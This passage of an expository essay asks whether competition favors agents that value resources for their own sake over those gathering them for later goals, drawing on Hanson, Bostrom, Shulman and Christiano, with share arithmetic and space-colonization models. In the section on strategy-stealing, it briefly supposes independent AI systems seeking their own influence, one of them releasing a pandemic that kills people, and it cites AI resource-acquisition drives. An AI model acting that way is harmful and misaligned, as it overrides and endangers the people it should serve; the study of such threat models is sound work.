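# Whether selection favors agents that acquire resources for their own sake over agents that acquire them as a means

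## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People, firms and states all gather resources, and so might advanced AI systems or civilizations that spread between the stars. Some agents want resources for their own sake, while others want them for what they can later buy or build. Economists, evolutionary theorists and writers on the long-run future have asked whether competition favors the first kind, so that agents who want only more wealth come to hold a growing share of it.

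For example, two endowments might own the same portfolio and earn the same return. The trustees of the first want the fund to grow and have no further plan for it, while the trustees of the second want to build hospitals but have decided not to start building before 2100. Today both boards reinvest every dollar, so an auditor who saw only the accounts could not tell which was which.

One view is that the hospital fund must lose, because its trustees will eventually spend money on hospitals while the rival fund keeps compounding. Another is that selection favors neither fund until the first hospital is built, and by then there may be little left to compete for. Both views could be right about the same two funds at different times, so much of the dispute is about timing. The rest is about whether the two boards would behave alike before the first hospital is built.

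The dispute developed mostly in writing about space. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled a wave of interstellar colonization and concluded that colonists at the front would come to value whatever kept them at the front. The philosopher Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worried that agents with a taste for love, play and art would lose out to agents that only maximize their own fitness. Carl Shulman answered in 2012 that a civilization with humane goals could put off nearly all its spending until the race for territory was over. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, compared the two positions and left open how strong the selection effect would be. In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete at all, and treated a rival that cares only about growing and consuming as the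 hardest case.

### Goals, spending and selection

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it expects it to help achieve a final goal. A change in the agent's beliefs usually shows which kind of goal it has. Someone who is saving for a house loses the reason to save on learning that no house will ever come up for sale, while someone who simply likes having money keeps saving.

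A terminal accumulator is an agent for which having or gaining resources is a final goal. An instrumental accumulator gathers resources only because they will later serve a different final goal. Real people are usually a mixture. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) attributes much human accumulation to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence, as well as comfort and sometimes altruistic projects. A terminal accumulator can have other final goals too, like a miser who also loves opera and spends money on tickets. A pure accumulator has no other final goal and gives up resources only to gain more. The first endowment is a pure accumulator. The claim that spenders must lose is strongest when the rival is a pure accumulator, because any other terminal accumulator also spends resources on its other goals.

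Spending here means using resources in a way that serves a final goal and does not help the agent keep or gain resources. Investment means using them in a way that does help, such as on machinery, research or guards. Bostrom makes nearly the same distinction in the 2004 paper, between "consumption" by agents that still care about the good things in life and "investment" in enterprises that may produce something to consume later.

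Whether an action is spending or investment depends on its effects, which are not always obvious from the outside. A party is spending if the host just likes parties, but investment if the host needs allies. A peacock's tail attracts peahens even though it looks wasteful, because only a fit bird can grow and carry one. Expensive tastes therefore put an agent at a disadvantage only to the extent that indulging them brings nothing back. Bostrom doubts that their value as display will protect such tastes forever. Lenders already trust bank statements over designer suits, and future agents may find ways to prove what they own and can do that take even fewer resources.

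Selection here means any process in which some types of agent come to hold a growing share of resources or copies because of how they behave. An agent can lose by running out of resources and dying, but it can also lose while surviving indefinitely, and even prospering, if its share of the total shrinks. For example, if two funds start at $100 million each and one doubles while the other quadruples, the first fund's share of their combined wealth falls from half to a third. Most of the arguments about spending concern this second way of losing.

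It also matters what the share is a share of. Economists who study markets usually count wealth, biologists count descendants, and writers on space colonization count territory. These measures can rank lineages differently. At the very front of Hanson's colonization wave, each settled star system launches many ships and on average just one of them founds a new colony, so a lineage that holds the front does not multiply. Lineages farther back multiply but fall further and further behind, so they do better than the leaders in number of colonies and worse in position.

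### Three kinds of terminal accumulator

The phrase "wanting resources for their own sake" covers at least three different values, and people who argue about selection often slide between them.

An agent that values wealth for its own sake may want to hold a stock of it, like a miser who keeps gold in the cellar. Such an agent has good reason to avoid losses and no strong reason to take risks, so it competes poorly, even against an agent that spends some of its earnings. For example, a rival that earns 5 percent a year and spends a fifth of those earnings doubles its capital in about eighteen years, while the miser's stock of gold stays the same.

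An agent might instead want its stock to grow. Such an agent will reinvest, wait, and accept a risk when the odds are good enough. This is the first endowment, the opponent assumed explicitly or implicitly in most arguments about spending.

The third value is expanding as fast as possible, regardless of the resources this destroys. Carlsmith's example is an agent that reaches a new galaxy and burns it for perhaps a 1 percent gain in speed toward the next. An agent that wanted to end up with a large stock of resources would normally refuse that trade. Whether the expander wins depends heavily on the rules. In Hanson's model, nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star system, so it goes to whoever lands first, and speed at the frontier determines who wins. In a market where courts protect property, the same agent may just use up its capital.

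An instrumental accumulator resembles a grower much more than an expander. The hospital trustees and the trustees who only want growth both want the largest usable fund at some later date, and neither has any use for growth that consumes the fund. An argument that patient spenders can match growers might therefore be sound and still not hold for expanders. Similarly, the miser's poor record doesn't show that growers will do poorly.

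### Why other goals also call for resources

The view that the two types look alike depends on the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to gather resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

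Bostrom generalized the point in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have a reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. The instrumental accumulator likewise has a reason to gather resources, and that reason lapses once more resources would no longer help.

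The argument for resources in particular depends on technology. A resource's value depends on what an agent can turn it into, and with mature technology an agent could turn matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defenses. Technology also makes resources easier to acquire. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself from local materials, a single successful launch could in time bring in a large part of the reachable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Even a slight benefit would then be reason enough to acquire more. Bostrom extends the argument to some odd cases. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to plan better and guard the planet more heavily. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep adding equipment to check that it really had made 32.

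Bostrom makes the case for unlimited acquisition mainly for an agent with no serious rivals. Agents that compete with others of similar power may not find further gathering worthwhile, and Bostrom says that strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. Selection requires rivals, so it operates where the thesis is least secure. An agent can also have a reason to gather resources without having a reason to gather them as hard as a pure accumulator would. The agent with 32 paperclips might expand if doing so took almost no effort, but it is hard to see why it would risk its paperclips to do so.

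### Results and motives

Both sides of the dispute rely on a principle from the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that a firm survives because of the profit it actually makes, whatever reasoning or motive lay behind it. The profit doesn't have to be the highest possible. The firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Alchian at the start of a long line of economic argument that markets end up full of firms that behave as if they maximized profit. Milton Friedman was the best-known proponent of this argument. Such a market would look as though terminal accumulators ran every firm, even if every owner wanted the money for something else.

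Both the defender and the critic of the hospital fund can use Alchian's principle. The defender can reason that the same conduct brings the same results, so the plan for hospitals costs the fund nothing until 2100. The critic can reason that if motives do not count, good motives are no protection, and a dollar given to a hospital reduces the fund as much as a dollar lost on a bad bet. Both inferences are valid, but they leave open the factual question of whether and when wanting resources for their own sake changes what an agent does, and whether the change helps it. A motive can also alter results without changing the agent's own conduct if other agents can discover it, because they may then refuse to deal with the agent or offer it better terms.

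Blume and Easley also caution that selection can work only on behavior that is already present, so it cannot favor pure accumulators in a population that has none, however well they would have done. They add that markets do not reliably select the most efficient competitor. Prices shift as capital changes hands, which changes the ranking of firms by profit, so inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Showing that a type of agent would grow fastest under fixed conditions therefore does not settle whether it would take over a market that its own growth keeps changing.

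### Whether the distinction itself holds up

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the others exist to pass on. No genes are terminal in this sense, but the genes for chlorophyll would look terminal, because they hardly ever change and the rest of the plant's genes evolve in ways that help to transmit them. The division would even make correct predictions. Ngo's explanation is that some genes came first and later ones evolved to fit with them, so the early ones are now very hard to replace without breaking everything that depends on them.

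Ngo suggests that human values develop from a few early ones. People find strategies for serving those early values, and the strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. We can describe the resulting goals by which ones have power over others and which would be easiest to replace, without assuming that some are terminal by nature. Ngo also doubts that an agent first gathers resources and only later uses them, because on this account its values are still forming while it gathers.

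Some of this seems right. The distinction is a matter of degree, and any account of selection has to allow for that. Goals that began as means can become ends. After seventy years of growing a fund for a hospital, a board may no longer have any members who much want the hospital. But plenty of means never become ends, and people can work at a job for years without coming to love it. To study selection, we only need agents to differ in whether they would ever stop gathering resources and spend them, and in what could make them do so. They plainly do differ in this, so we don't need a sharp line between the two kinds of goal.

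Ngo's objection is a problem mainly for those who say that a patient agent can wait and then spend as planned, because their argument requires the plan to last through the wait. It matters little to those who say that spenders must lose, since a fund whose trustees have forgotten the hospitals also never spends.

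## How spending shrinks an agent's share of resources

The argument that selection favors terminal accumulators, agents that acquire resources for their own sake, rests on compounding. An agent that spends a dollar also gives up everything that dollar would have earned, so an agent that never spends gains a little each year on rivals that do. Simple algebra gives the size of this advantage.

### The share equation

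Suppose two groups own the same assets and earn the same return r each year. The pure accumulators have wealth A and reinvest all of it. The spenders have wealth B and each year use up a fraction s of it on things they enjoy. A year later the two groups have:

- accumulators: A × (1 + r)
- spenders: B × (1 + r) × (1 − s)

After one year, the ratio of the spenders' wealth to the accumulators' falls from B/A to (B/A) × (1 − s). Both groups earn the same return, so it cancels. After t years the ratio is (B/A) × (1 − s)^t, which falls toward zero for any s above zero.

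For example, suppose the accumulators start with 1 percent of all wealth, so the ratio of spenders' wealth to accumulators' is 99 to 1, and the spenders use up 1 percent of their wealth a year. The groups have equal wealth when 99 × 0.99^t = 1, which takes about 457 years. After another 457 years, the ratio is 1 to 99. If the spenders use up only 0.1 percent a year, each of these shifts takes about ten times as long.

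| Years | Accumulators' share if rivals spend 1% a year | Accumulators' share if rivals spend 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 457 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 914 | 99% | 2.5% |
| 4,593 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 9,186 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The accumulators' share grows slowly at first, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the end. When the spenders use up 1 percent of their resources a year, the accumulators' share rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first century and by about 25 points in the fifth, so an observer could easily miss the early stages.

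Biologists use the same arithmetic for competing cells. Naugler (2010), in *Population genetics of cancer cell clones*, calculated that a line of cancer cells with a 1 percent reproductive advantage would grow from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population in 924 generations, or in 23 generations with a 50 percent advantage. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* applies the arithmetic to continuous growth, where only the difference between two cell lines' growth rates affects their relative numbers.

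If everyone earns the same return, its size doesn't affect the shares, but it greatly affects how well the spenders live. At a return of 5 percent, spenders who use up 1 percent of their wealth a year are about fifty million times richer than when they started by the time the accumulators catch up. At a return of zero, they have about 1 percent of their original wealth left by then.

This holds only if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth. Many spend a fraction of their income instead, and then the rate of return affects how fast their share shrinks. Accumulators catch up with spenders who use up a fifth of their earnings after about 480 years at a 5 percent return, and after about 2,300 years at 1 percent. In both cases the accumulators' wealth doubles between 33 and 34 times before they catch up, which takes less time in a fast-growing economy.

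### What selection might remove

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom considers what a contest of this kind might do to the things people care about. He imagines that some people become "uploads", human minds running as software. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days. Unless someone limited the copying, average income would fall until few uploads could afford to copy themselves often.

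In one scenario, uploads save effort by using specialized software modules to do their arithmetic, then to handle language, and eventually to make decisions about their own lives. Some prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so their share of resources shrinks. The result could be a very rich society with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because that maximizes fitness.

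Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic". He doubts that they could stop their competitors from eventually taking their property. Even if they kept their property and only their share of total resources shrank, he would still call the outcome a disaster, because the fitness maximizers would use up resources that could have gone to something more worthwhile. Eudaemonic powers that saw this coming might also cut back on their pleasures well before anyone overtook them. Bostrom describes these possibilities to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value, not to predict what will happen.

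The spread of farming is a partial precedent. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. The precedent is only partial because farmers won through greater numbers, and thrift had little to do with it.

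In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith extended the idea to values. He suggested that agents may gain a competitive advantage as they begin to value instrumental goods, such as power and resources, intrinsically, and that selection would then favor such values in many ways. The share equation alone does not support this because, by Alchian's principle, the accumulators' share would grow just as much if they held back from spending for some other reason.

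Carlsmith's suggestion therefore needs a reason why wanting resources for their own sake would produce the winning behavior more reliably than other motives do. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) gives such a reason for the desire to have descendants. Humans have a jumble of habits and desires that led them to have children in the environments where they evolved, but may not when conditions change. An agent that simply wants more descendants can work out what to do in any environment. Hanson therefore predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. He doesn't expect strict governments to prevent this, because selection would then favor whoever was best at winning over the government. He later partly changed his mind, suggesting in *More On Evolved Values* that agents may know this at some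 level while their conscious minds, which manage how they appear to others, embrace values that make a better impression.

The same reasoning could apply to wealth, since an inherited habit of thrift might fail in a new kind of economy, while an agent that wants more wealth for its own sake would adapt. But an instrumental accumulator can adapt too. The hospital trustees know why they want a large fund and can rethink their methods when conditions change. On Hanson's argument, then, terminal accumulators have an advantage over agents that act from habit, but a much smaller one over agents that plan.

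### What the result depends on

The accumulators eventually win only if their rivals keep spending, earn the same returns and get nothing back from what they spend. Wealth must also be able to compound without limit, and the contest must last long enough for small differences to add up.

**Continued spending.** The spending has to keep adding up, though it does not have to be regular. Giving up 10 percent once a decade reduces wealth about as much as giving up 1 percent a year. If the spenders in the example use up 10 percent of their wealth once and then stop, the accumulators' share rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent and stays there. Even spending that never stops has a limited effect if it tapers off quickly enough. A group that spends 1 percent of its wealth in the first year and halves that percentage every year afterward falls only about 2 percent behind in total. An agent that postpones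 all its spending loses nothing in the meantime.

Spenders who use up 1 percent of their wealth can keep pace with accumulators who earn 5 percent if they earn about 6.1 percent themselves, perhaps by investing better. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a market in which each trader follows one rule for how much to save and another for how to divide the savings among assets. A trader who saves at the highest rate and divides the savings according to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth. That trader may well want to consume, as long as it is patient enough.

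An agent that saves more can still lose share if it invests poorly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and traders bet all their wealth on each toss. The spender puts 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails, while the accumulator splits its money equally. Both face the same odds, so the odds cancel, just as the return did. Over ten tosses with six heads, the spender's wealth grows 22 percent relative to the accumulator's. If the spender also uses up 1 percent of its wealth at each toss, it still finishes about 11 percent ahead. The strongest case for accumulators therefore depends on their investing as well as anyone else.

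Governments can also change the returns. A yearly tax of 1 percent on the accumulators' wealth alone would exactly offset the 1 percent their rivals spend each year. Bostrom considers such taxes and subsidies, but a country that adopted them alone would grow more slowly than its neighbors, and selection would resume between countries. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power and no outside competitors, could sustain such a policy.

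The accumulators in the 0.1 percent example catch up only if wealth can compound almost without limit. At a 5 percent return, they would have to multiply their wealth by about 10^97 before drawing level. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so it is hard to see what such wealth could consist of. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, which is eventually slower than growth at any compound rate.

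Near a limit to growth, whether spending still shrinks an agent's share depends on what sets the limit. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, simulated two strains that grow at 8 and 9 percent per generation and share the same maximum population. The faster strain gains share at first, but selection fades as the population approaches the maximum. Something similar could happen between agents that live on a fixed flow of sunlight. Once neither can grow, an agent that spends its daily income but not its capital keeps its share. An agent that burns through a fixed stock of fuel, however, keeps losing share. Accumulators that can seize their neighbors' territory have not yet reached a limit.

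Spending here means using resources in ways that bring nothing back. Suppose a firm uses 1 percent of its wealth each year on good meals and long holidays for its staff, and the rested staff raise its return from 5 percent to 6.1 percent. The firm still grows at least as fast as a rival that buys neither and earns 5 percent. The meals and holidays therefore count as investment, and a sensible accumulator would pay for them too. Spenders fall behind only through purchases that do not pay for themselves.

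For living things, that point can be well above zero. Collins's *Natural selection and saving* describes a model in which evolution leads people to follow the "golden rule" of saving, the rate that gives the highest consumption successive generations can sustain. This makes sense for animals that must eat to raise young. Collins adds that people in rich countries save well below this rate, so the model describes their current behavior poorly. Software may need much less upkeep than a body, in which case less of its spending would bring back as many resources as it used.

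Over short periods, luck can easily outweigh a small difference in spending. If chance makes the two groups' returns differ by about 5 percentage points in a typical year, then over a century luck would typically raise the spending group's wealth relative to the other group's by about 65 percent or lower it by about 40 percent. Spending 0.1 percent a year would lower it by about 10 percent over the same century. At that rate, the effect of spending would take about 2,500 years to match the effect of luck, compared with about 25 years at 1 percent a year.

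Rapid change can also cut a contest short. Assadi argues that technology has recently changed too fast for the institutions best suited to any one level of it to take over, and that selection may get more time if progress slows. Rapid change protects less against accumulators, because reinvesting everything is an advantage at many levels of technology. In space, the length of the contest depends partly on how far each ship travels. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly a civilization could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, whereas long-range settlement takes only a few.

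Calendar time can therefore be misleading. If wealth could double every few days, as Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might, accumulators would take a few months instead of almost five centuries to catch up with rivals who spend a fifth of their earnings.

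## Why postponing all spending removes most of the disadvantage

The share equation implies that an agent would keep pace with a pure accumulator for the whole contest if it postponed all its spending until nobody could take anything more from it. Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2012 blog post about two civilizations that start to settle the universe.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman's two civilizations live near each other and begin to expand at about the same time, with nobody else in reach. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with large numbers of people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about enlarging their territory as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much to fill the universe with happy lives. But an even split with no waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the universe to themselves.

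Shulman's Eudaimonians travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for happy lives. They would do badly if they stopped to build homes at every star, because the volume a civilization reaches grows with the cube of its speed. As Hanson points out, a wave of colonists moving at 79 percent of another's speed covers only about half as much space.

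The main disadvantage of this plan is that the probes have to carry it with them. Both civilizations spread using self-copying probes. Each probe needs software capable of running a colony, astronomical data for navigation and a large library of technology, which together might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start producing happy lives one day might add one part in a billion to that. It could specify what to build, or just direct the probe to obey orders that arrive later, after the frontier has moved on.

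Data storage is also a small part of a probe compared with the engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment. Shulman therefore suggests that the extra instructions might slow the Eudaimonians by only one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by 0.01 light-years, or less than four light-days. Meteorites, supernovas and the uneven spacing of stars would change arrival times by much more.

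Shulman expects error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact through all this copying. He also accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources for extra speed, as the Locusts do, for as long as the speed gained them more resources than they burned.

### Why cosmic expansion matters

Even a handicap of one part in a trillion would be decisive if the two civilizations could keep expanding forever. Suppose they start 10 light-years apart. After a trillion trillion light-years of travel, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before.

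The actual universe doesn't have enough reachable space for this, because its accelerating expansion carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the farthest that anything leaving today could travel, even at the speed of light, at about 16.6 billion light-years. The Eudaimonians' handicap would not exceed the 10 light-years between the two home systems until the race had covered about 10 trillion light-years, roughly 600 times as far. Selection can make a tiny difference large only by compounding it, and the reachable territory would run out before that happened.

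The size of the handicap still matters a lot. Suppose both civilizations launch on the same day, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and nothing random happens on the way. Each civilization then starts up to 10 light-years closer than the other to the stars on its own side. The table shows what share of the stars within 10 billion light-years the Eudaimonians would get.

| Eudaimonians' slowdown | Eudaimonians' share of the stars |
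|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 49.96% |
| 1 part in 100 billion | 49.6% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 0.01% |

Shulman's figure could be off by a factor of about a hundred without changing his conclusion. But under these conditions, the conclusion would fail if the instructions slowed the probes by the same proportion as they increase the stored data.

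Random delays greatly reduce the slower side's disadvantage. Suppose each lineage of probes covers the 10 billion light-years in ten million hops, and chance makes each hop about a year faster or slower. Most of these differences cancel out, but they typically leave a lineage about 3,000 years early or late. A slowdown of one part in 100 million, which adds up to a century, would then make little difference, but one part in a million would add up to 10,000 years, and the Eudaimonians would still lose most of the distant stars.

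There may also be a top speed that both sides can reach. *Space races* calculates that collisions with interstellar dust would destroy probes above a certain speed, however much energy a civilization had for launching them. Once both sides fly at that limit, neither has an advantage in speed, whatever it wants the territory for. Getting to that speed would take only a very small part of the accessible resources, leaving the Eudaimonians plenty to spend afterward.

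### What happens at the frontier and behind it

Shulman was answering the picture of colonization in Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. The paper assumes that colonists have varied values, that colonies can act on them independently, and that selection has had enough time to determine what happens at the front of colonization. If colonists at the front could multiply while holding their position, some of their descendants could give up a little of that growth for speed and pull ahead. The lineages that stay at the front are therefore the ones that travel as fast as they can without dying out.

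This is why Hanson expects colonists at the leading edge to care mainly about staying there. If their descendants keep these values after falling behind, they will hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilizations. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The Eudaimonians would behave almost the same way at the front as Hanson's colonists, but they have a second instruction, to settle down when the race is over. Selection at the front can hardly remove this instruction, because it has no effect there beyond the slight disadvantage of carrying it. The model therefore gives strong reason to expect fast colonists, but much weaker reason to expect colonists who want only speed.

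Hanson largely accepted this in the comments on Shulman's post. He wrote that competitors who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of the resources that survive the race. To do so, they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, then use a star system only after it has fallen too far behind to have much chance of affecting the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

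In Hanson's version, unlike in Shulman's, the Eudaimonians don't have to reach the last galaxy before they start building homes. Each star system can switch from racing to spending once it no longer matters to the race, while probes thousands of light-years ahead keep going.

Hanson also pointed Shulman to his own earlier paper, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which argues that a lineage can remain competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources, far behind the front, to colonists who stop trying to catch up. Selection works only weakly against this, because the main loss is the slim chance that those resources would have helped someone get back to the front.

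In this later account, the colonists who stay behind determine who ends up with the territory, because they can repel latecomers. Sending an invasion force across space takes more resources than the captured system is worth. A lineage's eventual holdings in a region therefore depend on how much of the front it held there and how often it left settlers behind. Locusts who never left settlers would own nothing in a region, even if they had won the race through it. If two lineages each held half the front, but one left settlers at 10 percent of its stops and the other at 1 percent, the first would start with ten times as many settled systems.

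This helps the Eudaimonians, but it also tempts them to stop early. Hanson notes that colonists who settle down sooner can claim more of the abandoned systems around them. A lineage that settled early too often would advance more slowly and hold less of the front farther out. His conclusions also depend on many assumptions, including that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone. He gives these assumptions together at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

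Postponing spending can preserve an agent's share of resources only if the agent has one, so somebody must first launch Eudaimonian probes. One commenter on Shulman's post doubted that anybody would, because distant happiness wouldn't benefit the builders. Shulman answered that launching any probes would take an enormous collective effort, and that few people would support a plan to spread Locusts. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers scientific information, a buffer against alien colonists and, from nearby systems, some physical resources.

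### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a contest that doesn't involve space, in which some powerful AI systems serve people and others pursue their own goals. If the independent systems find a good plan for gaining long-term influence, people with equally capable AI systems should be able to follow a similar plan. They would aim for flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. On this assumption, people's share of influence over the long-run future ends up about equal to their starting share of the world's resources, whether that is 50 percent or 99 percent.

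The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain two-player games. Suppose both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. The second player then can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Real competition has many participants who act at the same time and have different options. For example, an AI system could release a pandemic that kills people and leaves machines unharmed, while people have no equivalent weapon against the machines. Christiano discusses many problems of this kind, and treats the assumption partly as something people should try to make true.

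The assumption implies that terminal accumulators have no advantage before spending begins, because any method of gathering resources that works for them would also work for instrumental accumulators. Shulman's argument is a special case in which the method to copy is simply to build probes and send them out as fast as possible.

Agents whose values seem poorly suited to expansion could still colonize space first, to avoid falling behind, and pursue those values later. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". Buhler calls Shulman's version "far from unassailable", but credits it with showing that many different values give an agent reason to colonize space.

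Buhler also distinguishes selection between civilizations from selection within one. Shulman's example covers only the first, because his Eudaimonians all share the same goal. Buhler expects much more selection within a civilization, unless it fixes its values early. By the time a civilization launches its first probe, its factions may have competed for centuries over money, offices and control of the launch sites. Eudaimonian factions would have had to postpone their spending during those contests too, or few of them would be left to program the probes.

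### What an agent needs in order to wait

Postponing all spending makes sense only if an agent is patient and can pursue its goal later. The agent must also be able to tell when the competition for resources is over, and to keep the resources it has gained.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on next year relative to this year. Suppose a civilization's territory grows with the cube of time, and it has to choose a single date to stop expanding and spend everything. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stop after about 300 years. With 0.999, it would stop after about 3,000 years. To keep going for 10 billion years, it would need a discount factor of about 0.9999999997. Hanson's version requires less patience, because star systems far behind the front can start spending early.

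Delaying a launch can also help an agent arrive first. *Space races* describes two groups heading for a destination 200 light-years away. The richer group leaves at once at 83 percent of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 percent at first, so it gathers resources nearby before launching at a higher speed, and it arrives after 214 years. In this case, even a Locust would do better to delay its long-distance launches.

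The race for galaxies has a recognizable end, because a colony can work out when no unclaimed galaxy remains within reach. Most other contests have no such marker. If rival funds are still competing for the same investments in 2100, the hospital fund's share will start to fall once it starts building. If the trustees wait for the competition to end, they may wait forever, in which case they would match the pure accumulator exactly but never build a hospital.

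Space colonists couldn't all confer about when to stop racing. If a civilization expands at 26 percent of the speed of light, half of its final territory will be too far away ever to send a signal home, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. At close to the speed of light, by the same geometry, about seven-eighths of the territory will be unable to signal home. Orders sent soon after the probes could still reach them, but couldn't depend on reports from the most distant colonies, so those colonies would have to decide for themselves when to stop.

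*Space races* assumes that owners can keep what they have claimed, because a defender could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would have used resources on an invasion and gained nothing. This threat deters only invaders that want the resources, so it might not stop one that wants to eliminate its rivals. If Locusts can conquer settled systems, competition continues after every galaxy has an owner, and any resources the Eudaimonians put into happy lives are unavailable for defense.

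In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people assert that war in space favors the defender. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it does at about 80 percent, because everything in space is far away and hard to reach quickly. The commenter conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. Shulman accepted that the need for defense could disrupt very slow projects, but he thought owners could at least use up their resources quickly on computation before anyone took them. An agent that can spend quickly needs to hold its territory only briefly, though it gives up whatever a slower plan would have added.

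The Eudaimonians lose little by waiting if a happy life counts as much in ten billion years as it does today. Some goals even benefit from delay. Computers can do more with the same energy in a colder universe, and according to *Space races*, using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. An agent that wants as much computation as possible therefore has a reason to wait even if it has no rivals.

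Other goals have deadlines or depend on people staying in touch. The hospital trustees can't help anyone who dies before 2100, so a board that cares mainly about today's patients should start building now and accept a smaller share. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced civilizations might choose to lie dormant, notes that cosmic expansion will eventually separate galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity. A civilization that wants to remain a single connected society therefore gains little from territory beyond the largest gravitationally bound group it can settle. It could stop there and start spending while the Locusts were still expanding.

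## When different final goals lead to the same path of accumulation

Shulman's two civilizations behave alike partly because the race for galaxies leaves them little to decide. The owner of an economy that grows for centuries has far more choices, including how much to put into farms, mines, mills and schools. Even so, economists showed in the 1950s and 1960s that, under certain conditions, an owner who ultimately wants bread and an owner who wants ships should build nearly the same economy until close to the end.

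### The turnpike theorem

Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published an early version of this result in 1958. They considered a planner who cares only about having certain goods on a distant date, and compared the planner to a driver. Back roads are quickest for a short trip, but on a long one it is faster to detour to a turnpike (a fast toll road), stay on it most of the way and leave it near the destination. The economy's turnpike is the mix of goods that can all grow together at the highest rate.

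The 1958 proof covered only a two-sector economy. Radner's 1961 paper, *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, proved a version for many goods. In that version, every best plan stays close to the fastest-growing path except for a limited number of periods, and the limit does not depend on how long the plan runs.

Suppose two farmers each start with 100 sacks of corn, and each sack they plant returns 1.1 sacks at harvest. Both plan for 30 seasons. One wants as much corn as possible at the end. The other wants as much cornbread as possible, and making it takes two seasons, one for milling and one for baking.

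| Seasons completed | Corn farmer has | Bread farmer has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 sacks | 100 sacks |
| 10 | 259 sacks | 259 sacks |
| 20 | 673 sacks | 673 sacks |
| 28 | 1,442 sacks | 1,442 sacks |
| 29 | 1,586 sacks | flour from 1,442 sacks |
| 30 | 1,745 sacks | bread from 1,442 sacks |

The bread farmer has no reason to start milling earlier. A sack set aside after season 10 would make one sack's worth of bread, but the same sack, planted and replanted until season 28, would make more than five. If the farmers planned for 300 seasons, they would plant identically for 298 of them.

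This example leaves out the more surprising part of the theorem, because with only one crop there is only one way to grow. Suppose the farms also need oxen to pull the plows, and the oxen eat corn. Some ratio of oxen to corn lets both increase fastest. A farmer who wants only corn at the end will still breed oxen for most of the plan, and a farmer who wants only oxen will still grow corn. Near the end, the first farmer stops breeding oxen and the second feeds as much corn as possible to the herd.

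### Why leaving the path is costly

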